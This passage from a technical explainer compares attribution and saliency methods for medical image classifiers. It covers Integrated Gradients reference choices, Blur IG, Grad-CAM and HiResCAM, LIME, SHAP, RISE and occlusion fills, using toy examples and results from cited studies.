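This may matter for one of the first medical uses of the method. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black reference to compute a map for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) from photographs of the back of the eye. The map had negative values inside the lesions and positive values on their rims, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But some lesions, such as hemorrhages, are dark. If darkness raised the score, a black reference would give the inside of such a lesion negative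 values even if the network relied on it heavily.

The map also depends on how a hospital stores its films. Suppose two hospitals run equivalent versions of the toy classifier, one on films that show air as black and the other on films with inverted colours, and both use a black reference. For the same patient, the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0) at the first hospital and (0, 0, 1) at the second. Many programs also subtract an average brightness from the scan before it enters the network, in which case an array of zeros is a grey image, not a black one. An Integrated Gradients map is hard to interpret without the reference and the number of steps, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that researchers report both.

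### A healthy version of the same scan

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference with a score near zero. The toy scores run from 0 to 2, and the black and white images both score 1, so neither is suitable. The healthy image, with a = b = 0 and c = 1, scores 0. Using it as the reference gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which includes all three signs and adds up to the full score of 2.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose that, for real scans, the path should start from a healthy version of the patient's own scan, called a counterfactual, and end at the original. A generative network produces the counterfactual, and they tried two kinds. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it in a way that steers the result towards a healthy image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the scan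 into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier classifies the image as healthy.

They compared references on brain MRI, chest radiographs with pneumothorax, and manometry recordings, which show pressure in the esophagus as an image. The table gives the share of the map that fell outside the marked abnormality, so lower is better.

| Reference image | Manometry | Chest radiographs | Brain MRI |
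|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 random training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Healthy version (VAE) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A white baseline did slightly better than a black one on the chest radiographs, where the disease is dark, and much worse on brain MRI. This is consistent with the toy example if the tumors were mostly bright. But a black baseline has another advantage on brain MRI, because the area around the head is black and so gets zero attribution.

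The healthy versions did best overall, though at least 60% of the map still fell outside the marking. Part of their advantage comes from the method itself, because the map is zero wherever the healthy version is identical to the scan. A generator that changes only the diseased area will therefore produce a map confined to that area, whatever the network uses. For example, if a network relies on the metal token that Zech and colleagues found in the corners of radiographs, and the healthy version keeps the token, the map will not highlight it. The user could still notice the problem because the healthy version's score would stay high, but the map alone would wrongly suggest that the network relies on the diseased area.

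The gradients matter as well as the generator. When Geiger and colleagues displayed only the difference between each scan and its healthy version, between 87% and 97% of that picture fell outside the marking. Multiplying by the gradients suppresses many of the generator's changes that hardly affect the score.

### XRAI, expected gradients and Smooth Integrated Gradients

Three variants often appear in medical comparisons, two of which try to reduce the dependence on a single reference.

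XRAI combines a black and a white reference and then scores regions instead of pixels. For the toy image, the average of the two maps is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so all three signs appear. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) argue in *XRAI* that this treats all pixels equally, because a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1. But a pixel can get a positive value in one map and a negative value in the other, and averaging then cancels them. If c is mid-grey (0.5), the black reference gives it −0.5 and the white one +0.5, so the average is 0. Where the score changes at a constant rate, averaging only moves the blind spot from black to mid-grey, and much of a radiograph is grey.

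XRAI gets its regions from a standard program that divides an image into patches of similar colour. It runs the program at six levels of detail, so the patches overlap, then discards patches smaller than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges. It selects the patch with the highest average attribution per pixel and repeats this until the selected patches cover the image. Patches selected earlier rank as more important.

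Regions are used because attributions for single pixels can be unreliable. Kapishnikov and colleagues simulated two-pixel classifiers whose score dropped sharply when either pixel changed. Both pixels were equally important at that point, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them zero attribution because of how the classifier behaved far from that point on the path. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had positive and negative attributions for "cat", but the sum was positive for the cat and negative for the dog.

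Adding up values within patches makes sense, but the patch outlines come from the image, not the network. A hazy opacity without a clear border may share a patch with healthy lung, and a lesion of a few pixels cannot have its own patch. XRAI still located abnormalities best in Arun and colleagues' comparison of eight methods on chest radiographs.

Expected gradients uses many scans from the training data as references and averages the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced it in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), because any reference of a single colour makes that colour unimportant by definition. As a formula:

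EG_i = average over references x′ and over α of (x_i − x′_i) × [∂S/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)]

The values add up to the difference between the scan's score and the average score of the references. Suppose half of the toy classifier's training images are healthy, (0, 0, 1), and half are identical to the image being explained. Each healthy image gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) and each of the others gives (0, 0, 0), so the map is their average, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

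The toy patients differ only in their disease, while real patients also differ in the position of their ribs and the size of their hearts. Fading from one person's film to another's therefore changes the anatomy along with the disease. This may explain why expected gradients did no better than a black reference on Geiger and colleagues' chest radiographs, and did worse on brain MRI. Limiting the references to healthy patients hardly helped.

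Smooth Integrated Gradients keeps the single reference and works like SmoothGrad, but uses Integrated Gradients in place of the plain gradient. It is meant to remove specks. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace many of these specks to the path, along which irrelevant pixels can have large gradients that don't cancel out. *No Masks Needed* (2025), which derives outlines of abnormalities from classifiers, uses the implementation of Smooth Integrated Gradients in the software library Captum.

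Smooth Integrated Gradients adds noise to copies of the image but does not change the reference. With a black reference and noise of 0.2, the toy map is still almost exactly (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the dark sign c is still missing from it. On Arun and colleagues' chest radiographs, Smooth Integrated Gradients was the worst of the eight methods at locating abnormalities.

Guided Integrated Gradients, which is unrelated to Guided Backpropagation, deals with the specks by changing the path. At each step it changes the values of only the pixels with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10%. In Geiger and colleagues' tests it scored almost the same as ordinary Integrated Gradients with a black reference on all three kinds of image, so for those networks the choice of reference mattered more than the path.

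### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the fading images with a series that comes into focus. A Gaussian blur turns each pixel into a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off with distance. The path starts with a very wide blur, which narrows until only the sharp scan is left. If L(α) is the scan blurred with width parameter α, the attribution for pixel i is

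BlurIG_i = ∫ from α = ∞ to α = 0 of [∂S/∂L_i at the image L(α)] × [∂L_i/∂α] dα

In practice, the software sharpens the image in a limited number of steps. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient at the current blurred image by the pixel's change in value, then adds up the products for each pixel over all the steps. Completeness still holds, with the most blurred image as the reference.

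A pixel changes during sharpening only if it differs from its surroundings. The rate of change is a quarter of the Laplacian, which measures how far the average of the neighbouring pixels is above or below the pixel's own value. A pixel in the middle of a large uniform area gets no credit until the blur is wide enough to reach beyond that area. Xu and colleagues therefore describe Integrated Gradients as biased towards colour and their own method as biased towards shape. For a photograph of a baboon, Integrated Gradients with a black reference emphasized the light parts of the animal, while the blur path emphasized the outline of its head and limbs. In a scan, the blur path could give the border of a large lesion more credit than its interior.

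The blur path also shows the scale at which the network recognizes an object, because the software can add up the contributions from one range of blur at a time. For a Maltese dog, most of the score built up as the standard deviation of the blur fell from 3 to 0. For a steel arch bridge, most of it built up between 6 and 3. The dog and the bridge took up similar shares of their photographs, so the difference probably reflects the fine detail needed to tell dog breeds apart. A similar breakdown of a mammogram might separate the contribution of tiny calcifications from that of a large mass, which an ordinary heat map can't do.

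### Does blurring remove the need for a reference?

Xu and colleagues say their method eliminates the reference image as a parameter. They argue that blurring only destroys structure and never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. The Gaussian is the only blur that guarantees this while also meeting certain conditions of symmetry and consistency. By contrast, a path from random noise passes through patterns that are not in the scan, and the network may respond to them.

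To test whether the network processed the intermediate images like natural ones, they took 50 photographs from each of 100 classes and recorded the last wrong label the network gave along the path before the correct one. These labels were closer in meaning to the correct label on the blur path, with an average distance of 8.59 in a tree of concepts, compared with 9.17 on a path from random noise. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a network for scans might behave differently.

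In the toy case, full blur gives every pixel the average brightness, 2/3. The two bright signs add up to 4/3, which is still enough to keep the ReLU unit off. The unit stays off along the whole path, so a and b get zero attribution. Pixel c goes from 2/3 to 0 and gets an attribution of 0.67. The map is (0, 0, 0.67), which leaves out both bright signs, as the map with the white reference does.

This happens because the blurred image is itself a reference, and it isn't neutral, since it scores 1.33, higher than a black or white image. A radiograph with widespread opacity in both lungs could cause the same problem because it may still look whitish and diseased after heavy blurring. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) describes Blur Integrated Gradients as Integrated Gradients with blurred images in place of the black or white one. This is more accurate than saying it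 has no reference.

The user still has to choose a maximum blur, because software cannot blur infinitely. Xu and colleagues instruct users to make it large enough to leave no information in the image. If the toy path started from a weaker blur that only raised c to 0.3, the map would be (0, 0, 0.3).

A wide blur reaches beyond the edge of the scan, so the software has to fill in what lies there. If it uses a mirror image of the scan, full blur gives the average grey used above. If it uses black, more black mixes in as the blur widens, and full blur gives a black image. For the toy pixels in a row, the map is then (0.5, 0.5, 0), the same as with an ordinary black reference. This border setting, which few readers would think to ask about, can therefore determine which signs of disease appear in the map.

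### Blur Integrated Gradients on retinal images

Xu and colleagues applied the method to a network for diabetic retinopathy and discuss two images. In the first, the map from a random-noise reference highlighted a bright camera artifact on the optic disc, while the blur map marked the lesions but not the artifact. In the second, both maps marked abnormal new blood vessels on the disc, but the random-noise map also marked many places with no apparent clinical significance. A clinician would prefer the blur maps. But the network may have used the artifact as a shortcut, in which case the random-noise map correctly highlighted it.

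They also compared the maps with lesion outlines on 141 retinal images. The AUC here measures how well the map ranks lesion pixels above other pixels. The F1 score combines the share of the highlighted area that is lesion with the share of the lesion that is highlighted.

| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white references | 0.818 | 0.296 |
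| Integrated Gradients, random-noise references | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.831 | 0.293 |

Of the four, Blur Integrated Gradients had the highest AUC, by 0.003, and the lowest F1 score. Xu and colleagues report no margins of error, and with 141 images a difference of 0.003 could easily be due to chance. The random-noise reference had clearly the best F1 score, although its maps looked worse in the two examples. These figures give no good reason to prefer the blur path for finding lesions.

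This seems to be the only medical test of Blur Integrated Gradients against lesion outlines. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) later included the method in a comparison, but only on non-medical images such as birds, flowers and satellite views. Geiger and colleagues used a similar approach, combining a blurred reference with the ordinary straight path. There appear to be no published scores for the blur path itself on radiographs, mammograms or MRI.

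## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM computes its map from the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. It needs no reference image, and its maps show smooth patches rather than the specks seen in gradient maps. For a common type of network, Grad-CAM breaks the class score down by region and then drops the negative values. This makes it easier to interpret than most methods, but it also means the map cannot be used to check the score.

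### From feature maps to heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, the deepest one that still records where things are. The computation has six steps:

1. Run the scan through the network and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of the chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score z with respect to every cell of every feature map.
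3. Average the gradients within each feature map, which gives one weight per feature map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the scan and rescale it for display.

As formulas, with N for the number of cells in a feature map:

α_k = (1/N) × Σ over cells of ∂z/∂A_k(cell)

map(cell) = max(0, Σ over k of α_k × A_k(cell))

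All this takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first responds to a sign of pneumonia and has a 4 in the top left cell. The second responds to something that counts against pneumonia and has a 2 in the bottom right cell. All other cells are 0. The network averages each feature map, which gives 1 and 0.5, and multiplies these averages by the class weights +1 and −1. With no constant added, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

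| Cell | First feature map | Second feature map | Full map | Displayed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The full map in the table uses the class weights directly. Grad-CAM's weights are 0.25 and −0.25, because raising one cell by 1 changes the average of four cells by 0.25. The values in its map are therefore a quarter of those in the table, but this difference disappears when the software rescales the map.

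### Why the full map adds up to the score

A map computed directly from the class weights is a class activation map, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced it for networks that average each final feature map and then apply a single linear layer. ResNet and DenseNet, two designs that are common in medical studies, end in this way. Their class score is

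z = b + Σ over k of w_k × (1/N) × Σ over cells of A_k(cell),

where w_k is the class weight of feature map k and b is a constant called the bias. Subtracting b, multiplying by N and adding up the feature maps before the cells gives

N × (z − b) = Σ over cells of [Σ over k of w_k × A_k(cell)].

The expression in square brackets is the full map at one cell. Summed over the image, the full map equals the score minus its bias, multiplied by the number of cells. In the example, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, which is 4 cells × 0.5. Zhou and colleagues added up the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their maps add up to the score.

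This resembles the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The implicit reference is a last layer whose feature maps are all zero, which gives a score of b.

In the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) restate the identity and call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score. Suppose a network wrongly gives a healthy film a pneumonia score well above the bias. The full map then has a large positive total, so it must contain a red patch. Chapagai et al. conclude that a doctor who takes such a patch as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

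The identity doesn't determine where the patch appears. A total of 2 could come from a cell over the lung or from a cell over a metal token in the corner, and a patch over the token would still be a useful warning. But the evidence for false alarms is usually inside the chest too, and in Chapagai and colleagues' tests, using the location alongside the network's own confidence barely helped catch errors.

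### What the displayed map leaves out

The identity holds for the full map, but Grad-CAM displays only the positive part. In the example, the bottom right cell lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, but the displayed map doesn't show this effect. If that cell held 6 instead of 2, the score would be −0.5 and the displayed map would be the same.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the photograph. Keeping these values raised the error rate for drawing a box around the right object from 59.65% to 74.98%. Dropping them makes sense when the aim is to locate an object, but a doctor reading a radiograph may also want to see evidence against a disease. For example, a sharp angle between the lung and the diaphragm counts against fluid in the chest.

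Selvaraju and colleagues' localization test is also a doubtful way to judge Grad-CAM's design. Replacing the gradients with their absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against a class, lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%. They point out that most of the photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalizes a map for mixing up classes.

Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them recovers the negative evidence, giving a map of what lowers the score. In the example, this map has a 2 in the bottom right cell. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation.

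Rescaling also hides the strength of the evidence. If the 4 in the top left were 0.04, the displayed map would look the same. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still marked the right animals. The researchers rightly present this as robustness, but it also means that a map can mark a neat patch over the lung for a disease to which the network gives a probability near zero, so the map needs to be read together with the score.

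### Coarse cells and small lesions

The map can't be finer than the grid of the layer it comes from. Chapagai and colleagues used radiographs of 320 × 320 pixels, and the last layer of their DenseNet-121 had a grid of 10 × 10 cells. If a radiograph covers a 35 cm width of the patient, each cell is 3.5 cm wide. A lung nodule, which by definition measures at most 3 cm, can fit inside one cell.

In Jaheen's mammography study, Grad-CAM's grid cells were about 6 mm wide, small enough to locate a mass but too large to show which specks in a cluster of calcifications mattered. Relative to the rest of the breast, calcifications received about 3.5 times less saliency per pixel than masses. The coarse grid is not the only reason, because that ratio also includes results from occlusion and from Integrated Gradients, which works on single pixels.

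Enlarging the map hides the grid because the software interpolates between the cells. This produces smooth, rounded patches whose outlines look more precise than the network's last layer is. The coarse grid affects thin structures most. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps on a 14 × 14 grid to help outline objects and found that bicycles went missing, probably because their frames were too thin for the cells.

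A cell can also reflect parts of the image outside the patch it covers. Each 3 × 3 filter combines neighbouring cells from the previous layer, so after many layers a cell depends on an area much wider than its own patch. A red cell over the edge of the heart may be responding partly to the lung next to it. Enlarging the map is still reasonable because convolutional networks broadly preserve the layout of the image.

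Modifying a network to produce a finer grid can make it classify less accurately. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers of GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, added a convolutional layer and retrained the network, which changed the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The localization error with five guesses per photograph fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error with one guess rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. A hospital would probably not accept a less accurate classifier to get a sharper map.

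Taking the map from an earlier layer also gives a finer grid without retraining. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that in the VGG-16 network, maps from progressively earlier layers were steadily worse at locating the object. Earlier layers respond to local details that only later layers combine into objects. The sum identity also no longer applies at these layers, because more ReLU units lie between the layer and the score. Two studies can therefore publish different Grad-CAM maps of the same scan and network, and a reader can't interpret either map without knowing which layer it came from.

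### Averaged gradients and HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients in step 3 is harmless if the network averages its feature maps, because all the gradients within a feature map are then equal. Some networks instead give each cell its own weight. Suppose such a network has a single 2×2 feature map with 4 in the top left, 2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The weights are −1 for the top left, 3 for the bottom right and 1 for each of the other two cells, so the score is −4 + 6 = 2. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM shows 4 in the top left and 2 in the bottom right, which puts its peak on the cell that lowered the score.

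Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

map(cell) = Σ over k of [∂z/∂A_k(cell)] × A_k(cell)

In the example this gives −4 and 6, which are the actual contributions to the score. Draelos and Carin prove that the values match the actual contributions for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, as long as the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Neither method has this guarantee if the network has several fully connected layers. If a network averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer, as ResNet and DenseNet do, then CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are identical.

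To compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet so that they no longer averaged their feature maps. They showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of photograph and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. But only HiResCAM gave the exact contribution of each cell in these networks. The Grad-CAM maps looked more plausible because Grad-CAM's own averaging step had spread them over more of the object.

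Draelos and Carin also show two lung abnormalities on chest CT for which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Someone reading the Grad-CAM maps would have suspected a shortcut that the network did not use, though two examples are too few to show how often this happens.

*Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) lists published medical studies that the problem may affect. Some used networks, such as VGG-16, that end in more than one fully connected layer, and one took maps from several layers. One study described its method as CAM although its equation was Grad-CAM's. Readers of older papers should therefore check how the network ends before relying on its heat maps.

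Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing its maps with maps that record how much the score changes when part of a photograph is covered. The rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was the more faithful method, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the scan into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token with information from all the others. An additional class token collects information from the whole image, and a final linear layer usually computes the class scores from this token alone.

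To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, researchers treat each patch token as a cell and each position in the token's list of numbers as a feature map. Chapagai and colleagues' transformer divided a 320-pixel radiograph into a 20 × 20 grid of patches and represented each patch with a token of 768 numbers. They computed the gradient of the class score with respect to each number, summed the gradients over the 400 patches to get 768 weights, and used the weights to combine each token's numbers into one value per patch. They used the tokens entering the attention step of the last block. The patch tokens leaving that block would not work, because only the class token affects the score after that point, so the patch tokens' gradients are zero.

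The grid is finer than the convolutional network's, but the map is likely to be less reliable for two reasons. Attention moves information between patches, so a token over the heart may carry evidence from the lung. Without the averaging step at the end of the network, the gradients can also differ from patch to patch, which causes the problem that HiResCAM addresses.

Chapagai and colleagues' results fit this expectation. They divided the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so an evenly spread map scores 1. For the findings that each network reported, median scores across the three test sites ranged from 1.55 to 1.67 for the convolutional network and from 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer. The transformer's Grad-CAM scores also correlated poorly with those from LIME and SHAP (0.079 to 0.222), while the LIME and SHAP scores correlated fairly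 well with each other (0.508 to 0.615).

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026), a lung CT study, states in its abstract that Grad-CAM becomes much less faithful for a vision transformer. But its discussion of ten sample slices describes nearly the opposite. The transformer's maps pinpointed malignant regions, while those of two ResNets were diffuse and a DenseNet's often lay at the edge of the image. Precise maps could still be unfaithful, but the slices don't support the abstract's claim.

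Other evidence suggests that Grad-CAM is not weak in general. In the preprint *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared seven methods on a transformer for breast MRI. Grad-CAM was one of the two best class-specific methods in tests that remove the highlighted patches, and it did better than HiResCAM, whose guarantee does not extend to transformers. Its map of a malignant case was more diffuse than the others, but a diffuse map can be faithful if the network draws on a wide area. This result doesn't contradict the chest radiograph findings, which concern where the maps lie and how well they agree with other methods. The breast MRI network classified only 57% of the test cases correctly, and the ranking might differ for a stronger one.

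## Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and random masking

A hospital can apply perturbation-based methods to a commercial product whose internals it cannot see, because these methods only change the scan and record the output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods by three choices: how the method removes part of the input, which output it records, and how it turns the results into a value for each part. In medical images, the choice of replacement for the removed part causes the most trouble.

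### Occlusion with a sliding window

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their photograph classifier recognized objects or only their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same photograph was still visible, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

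The user chooses the window size, the step, what fills the window and which output to record. A large drop in the class score can barely change the probability. If covering a lesion lowers the score from 8 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.9997 to 0.993, and a map of probability changes looks almost empty. Jaheen therefore had good reason to record the drop in the class score for mammograms, using a 12.5 mm window that moved in 6 mm steps and blurred whatever it covered.

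The network runs once for each window position. At 6 mm steps, covering a breast of typical size in that study (159 to 198 cm²) takes roughly 440 to 550 runs. Volumes take more runs than flat images. *Automated triaging of head MRI examinations using convolutional neural networks* (2021) used a window of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels and a step of 5 voxels, which would take 13,824 runs for a volume with 120 voxels per side.

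The toy classifier's score is z = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b) − c, and the input is a = b = 1 and c = 0. Covering one pixel at a time with black gives the map (0, 0, 0), because either bright sign alone keeps the score at 2 and c is already black. Covering a and b together lowers the score by 1, but a one-pixel window can't cover both.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

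1. Divide the scan into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make N copies and grey out a random selection of superpixels in each.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the outputs: output ≈ constant + Σ w_k × v_k, where v_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

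The fitted values w_k form the map. To keep it readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed only ten superpixels to have nonzero values in their photograph example, so a blank area may have ranked just below those ten.

LIME's default settings are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). Chapagai and colleagues also used 1,000 copies for their chest radiographs. Fifty superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and 1,000 copies cover very few of them, so two runs on the same scan can give different maps by chance.

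For the toy image, fitting all eight combinations with black fill and equally weighted copies gives coefficients of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a constant of 1.25. LIME finds both bright signs, but its weighted sum predicts a score of 2.25 for the full image, and the actual score is 2. The result also depends on σ. If a copy's weight halves with each bright sign it loses, each sign's coefficient is 0.33. If the weight falls to a tenth with each loss, the coefficient is 0.09. With a small enough σ, LIME approaches occlusion of one pixel at a time and misses the signs again.

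### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its values from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are regions of the scan and the payoff is the class score. Suppose the software starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions one by one. Each region gets the change in score at the moment it appears, averaged over all possible orders. With M regions, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as

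φ_i = Σ over S of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [score with S and i visible − score with S visible],

where S runs over every set of regions that leaves out i.

The toy image scores 1 when everything is black. Whichever of a and b appears first raises the score to 2, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, and c never changes the score, so the map is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which matches Integrated Gradients with a black reference. Ordinary occlusion measures only the last step, when everything else is already visible.

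Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The values must add up to the score difference, absent regions must get zero, and a region's value must not fall if the network changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination of regions. But they take the regions and the way of hiding them as given.

Computing exact SHAP values requires running the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden regions, which is about a million runs for 20 regions. Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs because it fits a LIME-style weighted sum to a sample of combinations, but it weights them differently from LIME. With ten regions, a copy of the image with only one region hidden or only one visible counts 70 times as much as a copy with five visible. The fit must also match the classifier's score exactly when all regions are visible and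 when all are hidden, which corrects the mismatch in the LIME example.

Lundberg and Lee define hiding a region as averaging the model's score over everything that could plausibly be there, given the rest of the scan. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only choice consistent with the rules of probability. Because this average is hard to compute, programs often fill the region with pixels from other training scans or with an average value. Pixels from another patient's radiograph rarely line up with the surrounding ribs.

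Some maps labelled SHAP come from gradients instead. Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, with 50 radiographs as references and 100 samples per map. LIME and SHAP still required so much computation that the team ran them on at most 500 radiographs per hospital group.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid superpixels by using random masks. RISE draws a grid of 7 × 7 cells, keeps each cell with a probability of one half, and enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image with a random shift. Multiplying the image by this mask dims the hidden areas to black without sharp edges. After N masks, the value of a pixel is

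RISE(pixel) = [1 / (N × average mask value)] × Σ over masks of (output for the masked image × mask value at the pixel).

Random masking estimates the model's average output when each pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found noisy maps for some images.

If RISE masked the toy pixels independently, its map would be (2, 2, 1.75). Pixel c gets 1.75, the average score over all masks, even though hiding it with black changes nothing. Only differences between pixels matter in a RISE map, and a warm colour can disappear once the software subtracts this average.

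### What to put in the hole

The table shows what different fills do to the toy image. "Healthy" means the software replaces each pixel with its value in a healthy image, which is black for a and b and white for c.

| Fill | Occlusion, one pixel at a time | Drop when a and b are both hidden | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Mid-grey | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0, 0.5) |
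| White | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Healthy | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) |

A grey fill still affects the output here, because two half-bright signs add up to 1 and keep the ReLU unit off. Only Shapley values with the healthy fill include all three signs.

A fill value of "zero" is ambiguous, just as it is for a reference image. Chapagai and colleagues filled the hidden superpixels with zero. Their transformer takes inputs from −1 to 1, so these regions are mid-grey if the software fills them after rescaling the scan and black if it fills them before. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that masking an already preprocessed image implicitly chooses such a fill.

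A flat patch also makes the image unlike any in the training data, so the score may change because of the patch itself rather than what it hides. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. On a radiograph, a grey square over dark lung might pass for an opacity. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this in the preprint *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), using a model that answers questions about chest radiographs. On radiographs from Vietnam, covering the radiologist's box lowered the model's margin for its answer more than covering a random region of the same size. The difference was 0.568 with grey fill and 0.692 with blur, so the grey colour didn't explain the effect.

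Blurring avoids hard edges but may leave the disease visible. The October 2026 preprint *Hide and Seek* points out that a blurred region largely keeps its average colour. Blurring can erase the tiny specks of a calcification cluster but leave a large mass as a vague white patch. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier often still works when small regions are blurred, because it uses what remains and the surroundings.

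A fill made of healthy-looking tissue seems better suited to medicine. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) trained a network on healthy mammograms to fill holes from the surrounding tissue. They then searched for the smallest region whose replacement changed the classifier's output to healthy. To test the fill, they measured the classifier's AUC for separating scans with masses from healthy ones. It was 0.89 on the original scans and 0.88 after they filled holes in healthy tissue, so the fill itself did little harm. Filling the masses lowered the AUC to 0.83.

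But 0.83 is surprisingly high for scans whose masses have been removed. The fill may have left traces of them, or the classifier may have used something else. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on the same data, states that the scans with masses came from one release of the mammogram database and the healthy scans from another. The classifier could have used differences in processing as a shortcut. The follow-up also trained a second network to find the region in a single pass instead of by searching, which produced 75 maps per second.

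Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for a meaningful absence of disease: the class score is near zero, the image looks like a plausible scan, and it stays close to the original. A black square usually makes the scan implausible, and blurring a mass may not bring the class score near zero.

### Window size and superpixels

*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) warns that occlusion maps are sensitive to window size as well as to the fill. A window much smaller than the lesion leaves most of the evidence visible, while a large one also covers healthy structures and gives a coarse map. The median lesion in Jaheen's study covered 1.3% of the breast, or about 2 to 2.6 cm², while the 12.5 mm square window covered only 1.6 cm². Part of a typical lesion therefore stayed visible at every window position. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each radiograph into 256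 patches, and say that this grid may partly miss findings smaller than a patch.

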